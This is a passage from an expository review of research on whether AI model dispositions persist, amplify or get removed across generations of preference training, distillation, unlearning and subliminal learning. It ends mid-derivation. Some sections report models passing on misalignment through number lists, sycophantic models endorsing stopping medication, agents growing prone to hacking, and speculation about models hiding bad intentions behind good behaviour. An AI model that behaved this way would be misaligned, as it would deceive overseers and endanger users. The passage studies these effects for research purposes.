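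Roe and colleagues also trained models on free-standing documents instead of answers, to imitate on a small scale how generated text enters a pretraining corpus. They gave each model an opening, such as a headline about a teenager winning a science competition, and let it continue. Across four models and three traits, they found amplification in 12 of 270 trials. A single high score late in a run was enough to count as amplification, so some of the 12 may be noise. In the examples with Qwen3-32B, bliss and misalignment grew with 30 documents per generation but held steady or decayed with 50. In some of these cases, the trait grew again when the researchers changed the learning rate or the number of examples per training step, so chance cannot account for all of them.

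These results are fairly encouraging for expressed dispositions. If an assistant is openly kind, and developers fine-tune each successor on enough of the previous model's ordinary answers, the kindness could plausibly last for many generations. However, the experiments were small, used single questions rather than long conversations, and trained only a small set of added weights. They also give no reason to expect that copying alone would strengthen kindness that has become faint.

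### Preference training that continues from the last model

Traits grew much more reliably under direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt. One answer, $y^+$, is preferred and the other, $y^-$, is rejected. The loss for a pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right]\right).$$

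$\pi$ gives the probabilities of the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives those of a fixed reference model. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the training discourages the model from departing from the reference. The loss falls when the model makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

Roe and colleagues took the preferred answers from the latest model and the rejected ones from $M_0$, as if users always liked the newest model best. Each generation continued from the previous generation's weights in one version and restarted from $M_0$ in the other. The reference model was the one the generation started from.

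When training continued from the previous weights, the scores for lucky and bliss rose in most settings, sometimes nearly to the maximum. Misanthropy rose moderately and misalignment very little. When each generation restarted, the traits mostly stayed at the same level. The researchers saw growth in only one restarted configuration, which combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset, and those scores stopped rising after the second generation.

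Increases in a trait can compound when each round of training starts from the previous round's model. As a simplified example, suppose a round of preference training doubles the odds that a model shows a trait, and the original model, $M_0$, shows it in 1% of its answers. After ten rounds of building on the previous model, the odds are 1,024 times as high and the trait appears in about 91% of answers. If every round instead restarts from $M_0$, the odds only double, and the rate stays at about 2%. Updating the reference model each round makes compounding easier, because the loss then penalises distance from the previous generation and does not directly limit the total distance from $M_0$.

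In the continued runs, the early generations scored very close to the original model, so the training turned differences too small for the judge to detect into obvious traits. This is the study's most hopeful result for a faint tendency towards kindness, as long as the people or models choosing between answers favour it. If they favour brisk answers, the same compounding would make kindness rarer. Halving the odds ten times would take a behaviour from 1% of answers to about one in 100,000. Roe and colleagues tested only growth, so whether suppression compounds as smoothly is a guess.

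The researchers also trained one model repeatedly on its own documents, without restarts or preference pairs, and found that keeping the previous weights was not enough to amplify traits significantly. *Break Step* (2026) supports this with different measures. After three generations, the small model StableLM-2-1.6B had the same perplexity and variety of wording whether each generation continued from the previous model or restarted from the base. Amplification seems to require both training that favors the same preference each time and weights that retain the effects of earlier training.

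Commercial training can contain both, since developers may keep updating a deployed model based on what its users like. A feedback loop in training spread a verbal habit through several of OpenAI's models. Roe and colleagues suggest limiting how many rounds of preference training build on one another. A developer worried about losing a good trait could take the same precaution.

### The cost in coherence

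In the fine-tuning and document runs, traits that grew stronger usually made the text worse. One model with the luck trait reached nearly the maximum score by writing little except luck-related emojis. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the largest model in the study, began apologising repeatedly when its hopelessness trait grew. A high trait score can therefore come from a few fixed phrases, with little of the behaviour that the trait's name suggests.

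Continued preference training did less harm. Coherence scores mostly stayed high, and the number of plausible next tokens at first rose along with the trait, so the model was not simply settling on one phrase. But its sentences became much shorter, and the most extreme settings still produced incoherent text.

Roe and colleagues regard the loss of coherence as a natural safeguard, because developers would notice a model that writes only emojis. The sycophancy runs weaken this argument, because the models that grew more sycophantic remained fluent, though their praise was repetitive. They also approved plans such as stopping medication or replacing surgery with essential oils. Developers who checked only for readable prose could miss this change.

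### Why chains of learners return to their prior

Researchers studied similar chains long before large language models existed. Children learn a language from people who learned it the same way, a process linguists call iterated learning. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out what such a chain converges to if every learner follows Bayes' rule.

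A Bayesian learner begins with a prior $P(h)$, a probability for each hypothesis $h$ before it has seen any data. In their setting a hypothesis is a whole language, but it could equally be a disposition. After seeing data $d$, the learner has a posterior,

$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(d)}.$$

Griffiths and Kalish recommend thinking of the prior as a measure of how much evidence a learner needs before it adopts a hypothesis. A high prior means a little evidence is enough. The prior therefore covers everything that makes a hypothesis easy or hard to learn, including earlier experience in other areas.

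Suppose each learner picks a hypothesis at random in proportion to its posterior and then produces data for the next learner. If the teacher's hypothesis follows the prior, the student adopts hypothesis $h$ with probability

$$\sum_d P(h \mid d)\,P(d) = \sum_d P(d \mid h)\,P(h) = P(h).$$

Once the chain reaches the prior, it stays there. Griffiths and Kalish show that the chain also approaches the prior from any starting point, provided learners can sometimes move from one hypothesis to another. The first teacher's data enter the chain only once, while the prior influences every generation.

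An example with two hypotheses makes this concrete. Let every learner give a trait a prior probability of 0.2. Each learner sees one observation of its teacher, which correctly indicates whether the teacher has the trait 90% of the time. After an observation that points to the trait, the learner's posterior for it is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8} \approx 0.69.$$

After an observation that points the other way, the posterior is about 0.027. A teacher with the trait therefore passes it to its student with probability $0.9 \times 0.69 + 0.1 \times 0.027 \approx 0.626$. A student whose teacher lacks the trait acquires it with probability $0.1 \times 0.69 + 0.9 \times 0.027 \approx 0.094$. The long-run rate $r$ must satisfy

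$$r = 0.626\,r + 0.094\,(1-r),$$

which gives $r = 0.2$, the prior.

More observations slow the approach to the prior but don't change the endpoint. The table shows the chance that a learner has the trait if the first teacher had it and each observation is right 90% of the time.

| Observations per learner | After 1 generation | After 5 | After 20 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 23% | 20% | 20% |
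| 5 | 97% | 85% | 55% | 20% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 99% | 96% | 20% |

With ten observations, the trait seems almost permanent after 20 generations, although four out of five learners will eventually lack it. Roe and colleagues saw the trait persist for 20 generations in their larger runs, but those runs are too short to show whether it is stable or starting a similarly slow decline.

Learners who always adopt the likelier hypothesis behave differently. Suppose the single observation is right only 70% of the time. Even when it points to the trait, the posterior is

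$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.2}{0.7 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.8} \approx 0.37.$$

This is below one half, so the learner rejects the trait regardless of the data. The trait disappears in the first generation and never returns. If learners instead sampled from their posterior, the trait's frequency would still settle at 20%.

Better evidence can preserve the trait. If the observation is right 90% of the time, these learners adopt whatever it indicates, and the long-run rate is 50%, well above the prior. With ten observations that are each right 70% of the time, a teacher with the trait would pass it on with a probability of about 85%. In Griffiths and Kalish's two-language example, the result also varied with how noisy the evidence was, and it was identical for a wide range of priors.

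It isn't clear whether a language model is more like a learner that picks the most likely hypothesis or one that samples hypotheses in proportion to their posterior probability. Griffiths and Kalish note that gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, can be interpreted as a search for the single most likely hypothesis. But a trained model can also mix behaviors, such as by answering kindly in a fifth of its replies, and the result for sampling learners extends to those that average over hypotheses, weighted by posterior probability. A faint disposition would survive much better in learners that sample or average.

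The theorem also assumes that all learners share one prior. Chains that restart from $M_0$ meet this condition at least roughly, but continued preference training violates it because each model starts with tendencies that previous rounds have changed. The growth under that method is therefore not evidence against the theorem.

### Evidence from people and language models

Human learners seem to behave as the theory predicts. In an experiment from *Iterated Learning* (Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky, 2007), people learned a relationship between two quantities from examples and then produced examples for the next person. Within a few generations the chains settled on straight, rising lines, whatever relationship they started with.

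Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, looked for the same pattern in LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, two language models with about seven billion weights each. In each of ten generations, the current model wrote 50,000 passages, and a fresh copy of the base model trained on them. The models increasingly gave irregular verbs regular endings, writing "wringed" and "goed" by the end, and the share of irregular forms in English fell by 43%. Grammatical patterns whose use depends on context, such as rhetorical questions, disappeared earlier than plain sentences with a subject, verb and object.

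The researchers also scored how closely similarity in the form of sentences tracked similarity in their meaning, with less expected results. In LLaMA-2-7B, this score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 over three generations, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Chains that began with artificially regular text started higher, at 0.52, and still finished at 0.33. Guo and colleagues interpret the similar end points as the model's prior over language. They estimate that the unfiltered chains would be 95% of the way to their final state by generation 17.

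Selection kept the chains away from that state. When a larger model scored each passage on whether a reader could recover its content, and only the top 70% were used for training, the score was still 0.48 after ten generations. Keeping a random 70% had almost no effect. So a chain need not return to the model's prior if someone keeps selecting for something else, which fits how filters affected rare words in Le's experiments.

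These results resemble iterated learning, but they don't establish that the models are Bayesian. Guo and colleagues describe the link as a structural correspondence and say that nobody yet knows when fine-tuning approximates sampling from a posterior. The theorem also assumes that learners interpret data using the same probabilities their teachers used to produce it, but the researchers sampled text at a temperature of 0.8 and cut off the least likely tokens. After ten generations, the score for form and meaning was 0.24 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.37 at a temperature of 1. Those chains may just have been moving at different speeds, but the common end point may also partly reflect the sampling settings. If so, calling it the model's prior would be misleading.

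Experiments that don't change a model's weights show how such a mistake can happen. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024), Zhu and Griffiths repeatedly gave a model data in its prompt, asked for an estimate, and used the answer to generate the next data. In a task about coin flips, the estimates ended up near all heads or all tails. If this reflected the model's prior, that prior would assign most of its probability to completely biased coins.

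Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, offer a simpler explanation. Suppose a model always predicts the proportion of heads it last saw. After three heads in ten flips, it predicts 30% heads. Ten new flips generated at that rate might contain two heads or four, so the model then predicts 20% or 40%. This is the same chance process that removes rare words. As it repeats, the count eventually stays at zero or ten heads, with a 30% chance of ten, even though the model has no preference for biased coins.

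To tell the two explanations apart, Cui and Yu varied the starting data. A chain that converges to a prior should reach the same distribution whatever data it starts from. GPT-4o-mini's results depended on the starting data, much as the copying explanation predicts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct converged to the same distribution from every start. On a second task, estimating life expectancy, all the models did. A language model can therefore behave like a Bayesian sampler in one task and a simple copier in another.

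Unusually, GPT-4o's chains nearly always ended at all heads, apparently because the model avoided predicting zero heads, so a chain could only get stuck at all heads. A slight bias in individual predictions decided almost every final outcome. Dispositions could be amplified in a similar way, so the end of a long chain may greatly exaggerate what any one model in it was inclined to do.

The Bayesian account is best used to predict the direction in which a chain drifts. How fast it drifts, and whether a trait settles at a low rate or disappears, depends on details of training that the theorem leaves out. Comparing starting points is a useful test, but Guo and colleagues used only two kinds of starting text and measured grammar, and no comparable test exists for kindness.

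### What a new model starts with

If chains drift towards what their learners find easy to learn, the fate of a suppressed disposition depends heavily on the weights each generation starts from. Roe and colleagues mostly started each generation from assistants that had already been post-trained. Those models scored about 2 to 5 for hopelessness and 20 to 23 for sycophancy before anyone seeded a trait. On the Bayesian account, a seeded trait that fades should return to roughly these levels, and hopelessness did return to its original level in the runs where it faded.

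Now suppose developers start each generation from a base model trained on human text. Whatever that model learned about kindness is part of its prior, in Griffiths and Kalish's broad sense of the word. Students trained on only a few of a brisk teacher's answers might drift back towards the base model's own way of writing as an assistant, and become kinder than their teacher if that way is kinder. Students trained on many such answers would copy the teacher's briskness more faithfully. If the developers suppressed kindness again in each generation, though, any recovery might never show.

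The outcome changes if the starting model is an assistant whose kindness developers have already suppressed. Every new generation then starts out brisk, so returning to the prior would mean returning to briskness. At best, each generation would inherit the kindness in dormant form with the copied weights.

A student model that starts from random weights has not yet learned anything from people. Its prior consists only of the biases of the network's design and training method, such as the tendency towards simple patterns that Guo and colleagues think makes irregular verbs regular. Nobody has shown that such biases favour kindness, so the student would depend on its training text for any kindness it acquired. Roe and colleagues started all their chains from pretrained models, so they did not test this case.

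## An unlearned model distilled into new weights

Lee and colleagues tested whether a hidden skill passes from teacher to student through the teacher's outputs. They first put the teachers through unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model lose a skill or a piece of knowledge. They then distilled the teachers into students that started from random weights. In most of the experiments, the students relearned the hidden skill far more slowly than their teachers did. This is the most direct test of whether distillation can turn suppression into removal, although it covers skills rather than dispositions.

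### Same outputs, different weights

The researchers trained small models from scratch so that they could control each one's training data. For the language experiments, they trained a reference model with about 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. They trained an "oracle" of the same design on only the English, so it had no exposure to Korean, the skill they wanted to remove. The arithmetic models had about 300 million weights. The reference model learned all four operations along with ordinary English text, while the oracle learned only addition and subtraction.

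They then trained two students to reproduce the oracle's next-token probabilities, using forward KL. One student was a copy of the reference model, so it already knew Korean (or multiplication and division). The other started from random weights. The training text included the forgotten domain, so both students learned the oracle's responses to Korean as well as English, and both matched it almost perfectly.

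The two models differed on the relearning test. The researchers fine-tuned each model on the missing skill for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens of Korean or 2 million of arithmetic, at ten learning rates. The copy of the reference model recovered the skill quickly at every rate, while the student that started from random weights was about as slow as the oracle. The test is severe, since in arithmetic this fine-tuning brought even the oracle to about 50% on problems of a kind it had never seen.

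The head start therefore came from the starting weights, and training on the oracle's outputs did not remove it. This result also matters for methods that save compute by distilling into the original weights. *DUET* (Zhong, Yang and Zhu, 2026) instructs a model in its prompt to answer as if it had never known the Harry Potter books, then trains a copy to give similar answers without the prompt. It reports that the copy resists prompts designed to recover the knowledge. That is useful protection for a deployed system, but it is a weaker standard than passing a relearning test, and the copy began with everything the original knew.

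### When the teacher only hides the skill

Developers who had an oracle could simply use it, so Lee and colleagues next replaced it with the reference model after unlearning. They tried three methods:

- Gradient difference (GradDiff) trains the model to predict the forgotten material badly while it goes on predicting the retained material well.
- Maximum entropy (MaxEnt) trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens when it reads the forgotten material.
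- Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes the model's internal activations in a random direction when it reads the forgotten material, and keeps them close to their old values otherwise.

Suppression with MaxEnt took only 100 training steps for Korean and ten for arithmetic. The model's loss on Korean rose from 3.47 to 12.38, close to the loss from giving equal probability to each of the roughly 256,000 tokens in its vocabulary. Its loss on English barely changed, from 4.94 to 4.99. In arithmetic, accuracy on multiplication and division fell from 87% to about 1%, and accuracy on addition and subtraction also fell, from 88% to 80%.

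A little fine-tuning reversed the suppression. The researchers therefore distilled each suppressed model into a randomly initialised student of the same design, using the same text and number of training steps as the original pretraining. The students behaved like their teachers but relearned the missing skill more slowly than the teachers did, in both domains and with all three methods. In some cases they were nearly as slow as a model retrained without the forbidden material. The researchers compare the teacher to someone who knows algebra but pretends not to, so their pupils never learn it.

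The weakest result was for RMU in arithmetic. The student resisted relearning better than its teacher did, but much less than the retrained model. The teacher scored only 62% on the operations it was meant to keep and still got 6.8% of the forbidden problems right. Lee and colleagues suggest that distillation works less well when the unlearning method is worse at removing the forbidden skill while preserving the others. This is plausible because the student can copy any forbidden skill the teacher still shows, but with only three methods compared, other differences between them could also explain the result.

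### Leaks through the teacher's probabilities

In the post that accompanied the paper, Lee and colleagues also report an outright failure. They trained a small model to stop telling stories that involved trees, then distilled it into a small student. The student relearned tree stories easily. They believe that a student trained from scratch on data without tree stories would not have done so.

A related preliminary experiment points to the likely cause. The researchers left the teacher unchanged and removed the forbidden material from the distillation text. In the simple-story version, where the forbidden material was stories with trees, the student still did well on it. Stories with trees resemble stories without them, so the teacher's probabilities on the permitted text were enough to teach the student what the filter had removed. The same filtering worked with English and Korean, which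 have little context in common.

Suppose, as one reply under the post does, that a teacher has learned that a company has data centres in two cities, and the developers delete every sentence that mentions the first city. When the teacher processes a sentence about the second, it will still give both cities a high probability at the point where the name appears. A student trained on the full probabilities therefore learns both locations, whereas a student trained only on the words of the sentence would learn just the second.

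Distillation can restore knowledge that unlearning removed. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) describes an unlearning method for models that handle both images and text. The student writes its own answers, and a teacher, instructed to say it does not know, scores them. If the student has already written part of the forgotten answer, the teacher tends to complete it. Copying the teacher's probabilities would then teach the student the words that another part of the training removes, so the method first deletes those words from the teacher's probabilities.

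A student can sometimes acquire a skill from text that has no apparent connection with it. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher learned to predict the outputs of a randomly generated neural network, which no student could have seen before. A student trained only on the teacher's general text partly acquired the skill. It scored 0.38 on a scale where 1 is perfect prediction, compared with 0.92 for the teacher and 0.27 for a simple linear model. The effect was substantial only when the student saw the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens. Nobody had suppressed the skill in this teacher, so the experiment does not contradict the results for Korean, but it makes it harder to assume that text is safe to train on because it doesn't display a skill.

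Kindness seems more like the tree stories than like Korean. A kind reply and a brisk one may use nearly the same words and differ in an opening phrase or in whether the model asks how the user is coping. Even a teacher whose kindness has been heavily suppressed might leave some probability on the kinder phrase. A student trained on the teacher's full probabilities would then learn a faint version of the behaviour.

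How often this would happen depends on what unlearning does to a model, which is disputed. A commenter under the post argued that an RMU model works roughly like a filter, producing noise when it recognises harmful text and behaving as before on everything else. Distilling it would then be much like pretraining on filtered data. One of the researchers guessed that small changes in the probabilities on harmless text matter too, but they had not tested this. If the commenter is right, the method should work best for abilities that appear in recognisable passages, and less well for a manner that can affect any reply.

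### Damaging the old weights instead of replacing them

Training a student from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues developed a partial version called UNDO, for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs. They suppress a skill, damage the suppressed model's weights, and then distil the undamaged suppressed model into the damaged one until it works properly again. The student's starting weights are

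$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is a set of random weights like those of a new network. With $\alpha = 0$ the student is a copy of the suppressed model, and with $\alpha = \beta = 1$ it is entirely new. The main experiments used $\beta = 0.1$. At $\alpha = 0.6$, each weight therefore keeps 40% of its old value and gains 6% of a random one. Most of the damage comes from shrinking the old weights, and in a separate test with $\beta = 0$, shrinking alone also worked.

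To score the result, the researchers compared performance on the forgotten skill after relearning, $P$, across three models:

$$\text{robustness} = \frac{P_{\text{UNDO}} - P_{\text{suppressed}}}{P_{\text{retrained}} - P_{\text{suppressed}}}.$$

If relearning takes the suppressed model to 90%, the retrained model to 50% and the UNDO model to 70%, the UNDO model scores 0.5, halfway between suppression alone and retraining without the forbidden data.

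Robustness rose with $\alpha$, and so did the computation needed to bring the student back to 95% of the teacher's performance on the retained skill. For Korean, even $\alpha = 0.2$ slowed relearning noticeably, and robustness increased roughly linearly with computation. For multiplication and division, robustness improved meaningfully only when $\alpha$ was about 0.55 or more. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of retraining with 60–80% of the computation. It also remained robust over 500 relearning steps, while two methods designed to resist relearning without such damage deteriorated badly.

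The commenter who compared RMU to a filter called UNDO's results underwhelming, because reaching half the robustness of retraining took about 30% of the computation. One of the researchers replied that no such trade-off had been available before, and that UNDO needs far fewer labels than filtering. Its unlearning step used labelled examples amounting to less than 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires labelling all of it.

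The test on a real pretrained model was less impressive. The researchers applied UNDO to Google's Gemma-2-2B, which has about two billion weights, to remove knowledge that could help someone develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. With $\alpha = 0.25$, it made the unlearning harder to reverse, but the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, was 4.88% lower on average. Other methods struck a similar balance between safety and general ability. Greater damage was much worse:

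| Damage ($\alpha$) | MMLU score after distillation |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

Since each MMLU question has four options, the last score is what guessing would achieve. Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little training. They distilled on 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the two trillion Google had used to train the model, while the small models needed 20% to 35% of their original data to recover from the same damage. This explanation may well be right, but it leaves open whether a large model would lose a skill if it were strongly damaged and then fully repaired.

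The intermediate settings matter most for a succession of models. They suggest that a successor built from partly altered weights can inherit part of its predecessor's head start in relearning a dormant skill, and that the skill does not disappear at any single point.

### Removal without new weights

Bruce Lee, the first author, took a stronger position in a personal essay, *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025). Lee argues that the same weights in a network support many behaviours at once, so removing one behaviour means rebuilding much of the network's structure, and methods that use little compute are unlikely to do that. On this view, a behaviour can't be removed without heavily damaging the network, and even heavy damage may not remove it.

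Later experiments complicate the claim that damage is what counts. *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) measured how far unlearning had moved each model's weights and how much the model later relearned. The overall distance predicted relearning poorly, with a rank correlation of −0.36, where −1 would be perfect. A score for whether the changes fell on weights that mattered more for the forgotten material than for the retained material predicted it better, with a correlation of −0.78.

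They explain this by how fine-tuning updates weights. In a simple layer, each weight's update is proportional to the signal coming into it. If a weight receives a signal only when the model processes forgotten material, fine-tuning on other text will barely change it, so an edit to that weight will last. This protection weakens once someone fine-tunes on the forgotten material itself.

Chen and colleagues used this idea to choose which weights to set to zero. The table shows their results for a model with about a billion weights that had learned facts about fictional authors. The relearning data included some of the forgotten facts. Extraction strength measures how much of the forgotten answers a model can still reproduce.

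| Method | Extraction strength after unlearning | After relearning | General performance after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the facts | 0.064 | 0.071 | 0.597 |
| GradDiff | 0.123 | 0.441 | 0.600 |
| RMU | 0.105 | 0.742 | 0.601 |
| Selective pruning by Chen and colleagues | 0.099 | 0.201 | 0.526 |

Models unlearned by selective pruning relearned much less than those unlearned by the older methods, but they still relearned more than the retrained model and lost some general performance. Pruning carefully chosen weights can therefore achieve part of what UNDO achieves by damaging all of them.

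*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) further challenges Lee's view. Across 50 unlearning runs, each followed by the same fine-tuning attack, fine-tuning did not restore what the model had forgotten before its loss on retained material rose by 0.1%. It could usually reverse only what the model had forgotten after that point. This suggests that damage makes unlearning fragile, whereas Lee's essay treats damage as a condition of success. The two don't flatly contradict each other, because UNDO repairs its damage by distillation before anyone tests the model, and the CIR experiment did not include that step.

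More recent work has slowed relearning without stopping it. Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, located the parts of a model most responsible for hazardous knowledge and changed only those. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B fell from 62.1% to 38.9% on questions about such knowledge while keeping 95.8% of its general performance. Sufficiently strong fine-tuning still brought some of the knowledge back. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a way to confine chosen knowledge to designated weights during pretraining so that it can be removed later, and reports that the removal withstood fine-tuning. This method requires developers to decide before pretraining what they may want to remove.

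Luong and Chen (2026), in *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead*, shrink weights too, but towards an earlier version of the model instead of towards zero. Let $\theta_b$ be the weights before fine-tuning and $\tau$ the total change that fine-tuning made. Shrinking that change by a fraction $\rho$ weakens everything the model learned in fine-tuning. A short period of training on the retained data then restores the part of the change that those data support, written $P\tau$. In an idealised linear model, the result is

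$$\theta_b + (1-\rho)\tau + \rho P\tau = \theta_b + \tau - \rho(\tau - P\tau).$$

The only thing lost is a fraction $\rho$ of what the forgotten data alone had taught. Luong and Chen use the resulting change in the model's predictions to build a target for distillation. In a test on a real model, it captured about 80% of the difference between the fine-tuned model and one that had never seen the forgotten data.

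This method could have the opposite effect on a disposition learned in pretraining. If a model learned kindness from human text and briskness from later training, shrinking its weights towards their values before the later training would weaken the briskness and might bring the kindness back. UNDO shrinks the weights towards those of a network that has learned nothing, so it would weaken both dispositions, and distillation would then rebuild whatever behaviour the brisk teacher shows.

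### From skills to dispositions

Lee extends the argument from skills to motives. If a model hides bad intentions behind good behaviour, a student with random weights sees only the behaviour and would learn to be what the teacher pretends to be. By the same reasoning, a teacher that suppresses its kindness and acts brisk would produce a student that really is brisk. Lee presents this mechanism as speculation and supports it with the theorem that ties subliminal learning to shared initialisation. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) has since weakened that support by finding that preferences can pass between models with different starting weights, though usually more weakly than within one model. However, the students in that study had all been pretrained, so the result does not show that a student with random weights would acquire a hidden preference.

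Lee and colleagues were more cautious in the discussion under their post. One of them expected ordinary good behaviour, such as not saying harmful things to users, to pass to a student model and perhaps become more robust. They also suggested that a pretrained model might contain many characters, that later training might select one, and that distillation might mainly pass on the selected character. They did not know whether distillation would reliably transfer a hidden goal.

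The main difficulty with the inference is that a kind model needs few skills that a brisk one doesn't. To comfort a grieving user, a model has to recognise grief, predict what might help and phrase it tactfully. A brisk assistant needs the same abilities to answer medical questions or close a sale. The skills were much easier to separate in the Korean experiment, because a student model can speak good English without knowing any Korean. Das and Roy found that even the internal patterns for hazardous knowledge partly overlapped with those for general tasks.

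A new student trained by a brisk teacher might therefore learn kindness from a handful of examples. That would not prove that it had inherited anything, because a model with the same social skills that had never behaved kindly might need just as few. In that case, the disposition would count as removed by the definition used here, since the student had no head start over the comparison model, yet anyone could restore it in minutes. Removing a skill such as Korean means that restoring it takes a lot of training, but this may not be true of dispositions.

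The training text also differs. Lee and colleagues distilled on the original pretraining data, half of which was Korean in the language experiments. The student was therefore trained on about a billion tokens of Korean and learned to match its suppressed teacher's predictions on all of it. The equivalent for kindness would be a very large number of conversations with grieving, frightened or powerless people, each paired with a brisk teacher's predictions. Distillation mainly on code and mathematics would include few such conversations, so how the student treated a grieving user would depend on how it generalised from other material.

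The pretraining data also consisted of documents, not the teacher's own replies. Unlearning had made the teacher bad at predicting Korean wherever it appeared. Training an assistant to be brisk is less thorough, because the assistant can still predict what one character in a novel will say to comfort another. If developers distilled such an assistant on human text, the student would learn a good deal from its probabilities about how kind people talk, but would not necessarily learn to behave that way itself.

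Many students in commercial use start from pretrained weights, not random ones. The Qwen and Llama models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's reasoning model, for example, had already learned about human behaviour in pretraining. If the teacher had a dormant disposition to be kind, it might well have been lost in distillation, while the student kept one that it had learned independently and that training on the teacher's text then suppressed. Kindness would return quickly in a relearning test, but the test would not show which model it came from.

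Researchers also haven't agreed on what counts as removing a disposition. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* that researchers should use the term "unlearning" only when they can name the exact data to be forgotten and compare the result with a model retrained without that data. They point out that a model can fail the questions in a deleted set of mathematical examples but keep the general reasoning ability it gained from them. Kindness would be an extreme case, since nobody can cleanly separate it from the rest of human writing.

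Experimenters could get around this by planting a disposition instead of removing a natural one. They could train two small models from scratch on the same text, but give the first extra documents that teach a particular way of treating people. They would then train that behaviour out of the first model, distil both models into students with random weights, and compare how fast each student learned the behaviour. If the first model's student learned it faster, some of the suppressed disposition must have passed through the teacher's outputs. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

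## Traits transmitted through unrelated data

Lee and colleagues' student models started from random weights. If teacher and student instead start from the same weights, the teacher's text can pass on traits that no reader could detect in it. For example, a language model can acquire a liking for owls by training on lists of numbers written by a copy of the same model that had that liking. Because of this effect, called subliminal learning, a hidden disposition might pass to a successor through outputs that never show it.

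### The number experiment

Alex Cloud and colleagues published the main demonstration in *Nature* in April 2026. They instructed GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to have a favourite animal or tree, and then had it write only numbers. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure, which most later studies have copied. The instructed model, called the teacher, continues a short list of numbers, and the researchers discard any answer that contains anything other than numbers. They then fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, without the instruction, on the remaining lists and ask it to name its favourite animal.

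According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), the students named the teacher's favourite over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students of a teacher with no favourite. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code. Students of a misaligned teacher gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations. These effects occurred mainly when teacher and student were the same model. *Beyond Owls* reports that students also became better at counting letters and more prone to hacking while acting as agents, but both effects depended closely on the details of the set-up.

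A much smaller version of the experiment is easier to analyse. The teacher is a small network that learns to classify handwritten digits. It has ten outputs for the digits and a few spare outputs that are not used in its training. A student with the teacher's initial weights then learns to match only the spare outputs, on images of random noise. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026), the student classified 55% of real digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing, even though it had never trained on digit images or labels.

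### Why imitation moves a student towards its teacher

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains part of this. The core of the proof takes only a few lines for a single small training step and a squared loss, using the approach in Zhang and Chen's *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026).

Let $\theta_0$ be the list of weights from which teacher and student both start. The teacher's training changes this list by $d$, so the teacher's weights are $\theta_0 + d$. Let $f(\theta)$ be the list of all outputs that a model with weights $\theta$ gives on the student's training inputs. The Jacobian $J$ is a table, with one row per output and one column per weight, of how fast each output changes as each weight changes, measured at $\theta_0$. If $d$ is small, the teacher's outputs differ from those of the starting model by about

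$$f(\theta_0 + d) - f(\theta_0) \approx J d.$$

The student minimises half the squared difference between its own outputs and the teacher's:

$$L(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert f(\theta) - f(\theta_0 + d) \rVert^2.$$

At the start, the gradient of this loss is about $-J^\top J d$. The symbol $J^\top$ stands for $J$ with its rows and columns swapped, and it converts differences in outputs into changes in weights. Gradient descent moves the weights against the gradient, so with a step size $\eta$ the student's first step is

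$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, J^\top J d.$$

Multiplying this step by the teacher's change $d$ shows whether the two point the same way:

$$d^\top \Delta\theta = \eta\, d^\top J^\top J d = \eta\, \lVert J d \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The product is a sum of squares, so it can't be negative. The inputs, whether essays, numbers or noise, determine $J$ and therefore how far the student moves, but they can't make it move away from the teacher. The product is zero only if the teacher's change has no first-order effect on any of the outputs. When the student matches probabilities instead of raw outputs, another matrix appears between $J^\top$ and $J$, but the product still can't be negative.

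The same reasoning applies to behaviour if the teacher acquired its trait in one small step. Let $L_{\text{trait}}$ be a loss that is low when a model shows the trait, and suppose $d = -\varepsilon \nabla L_{\text{trait}}(\theta_0)$ for a small positive $\varepsilon$. The student's step then changes its own trait loss by about

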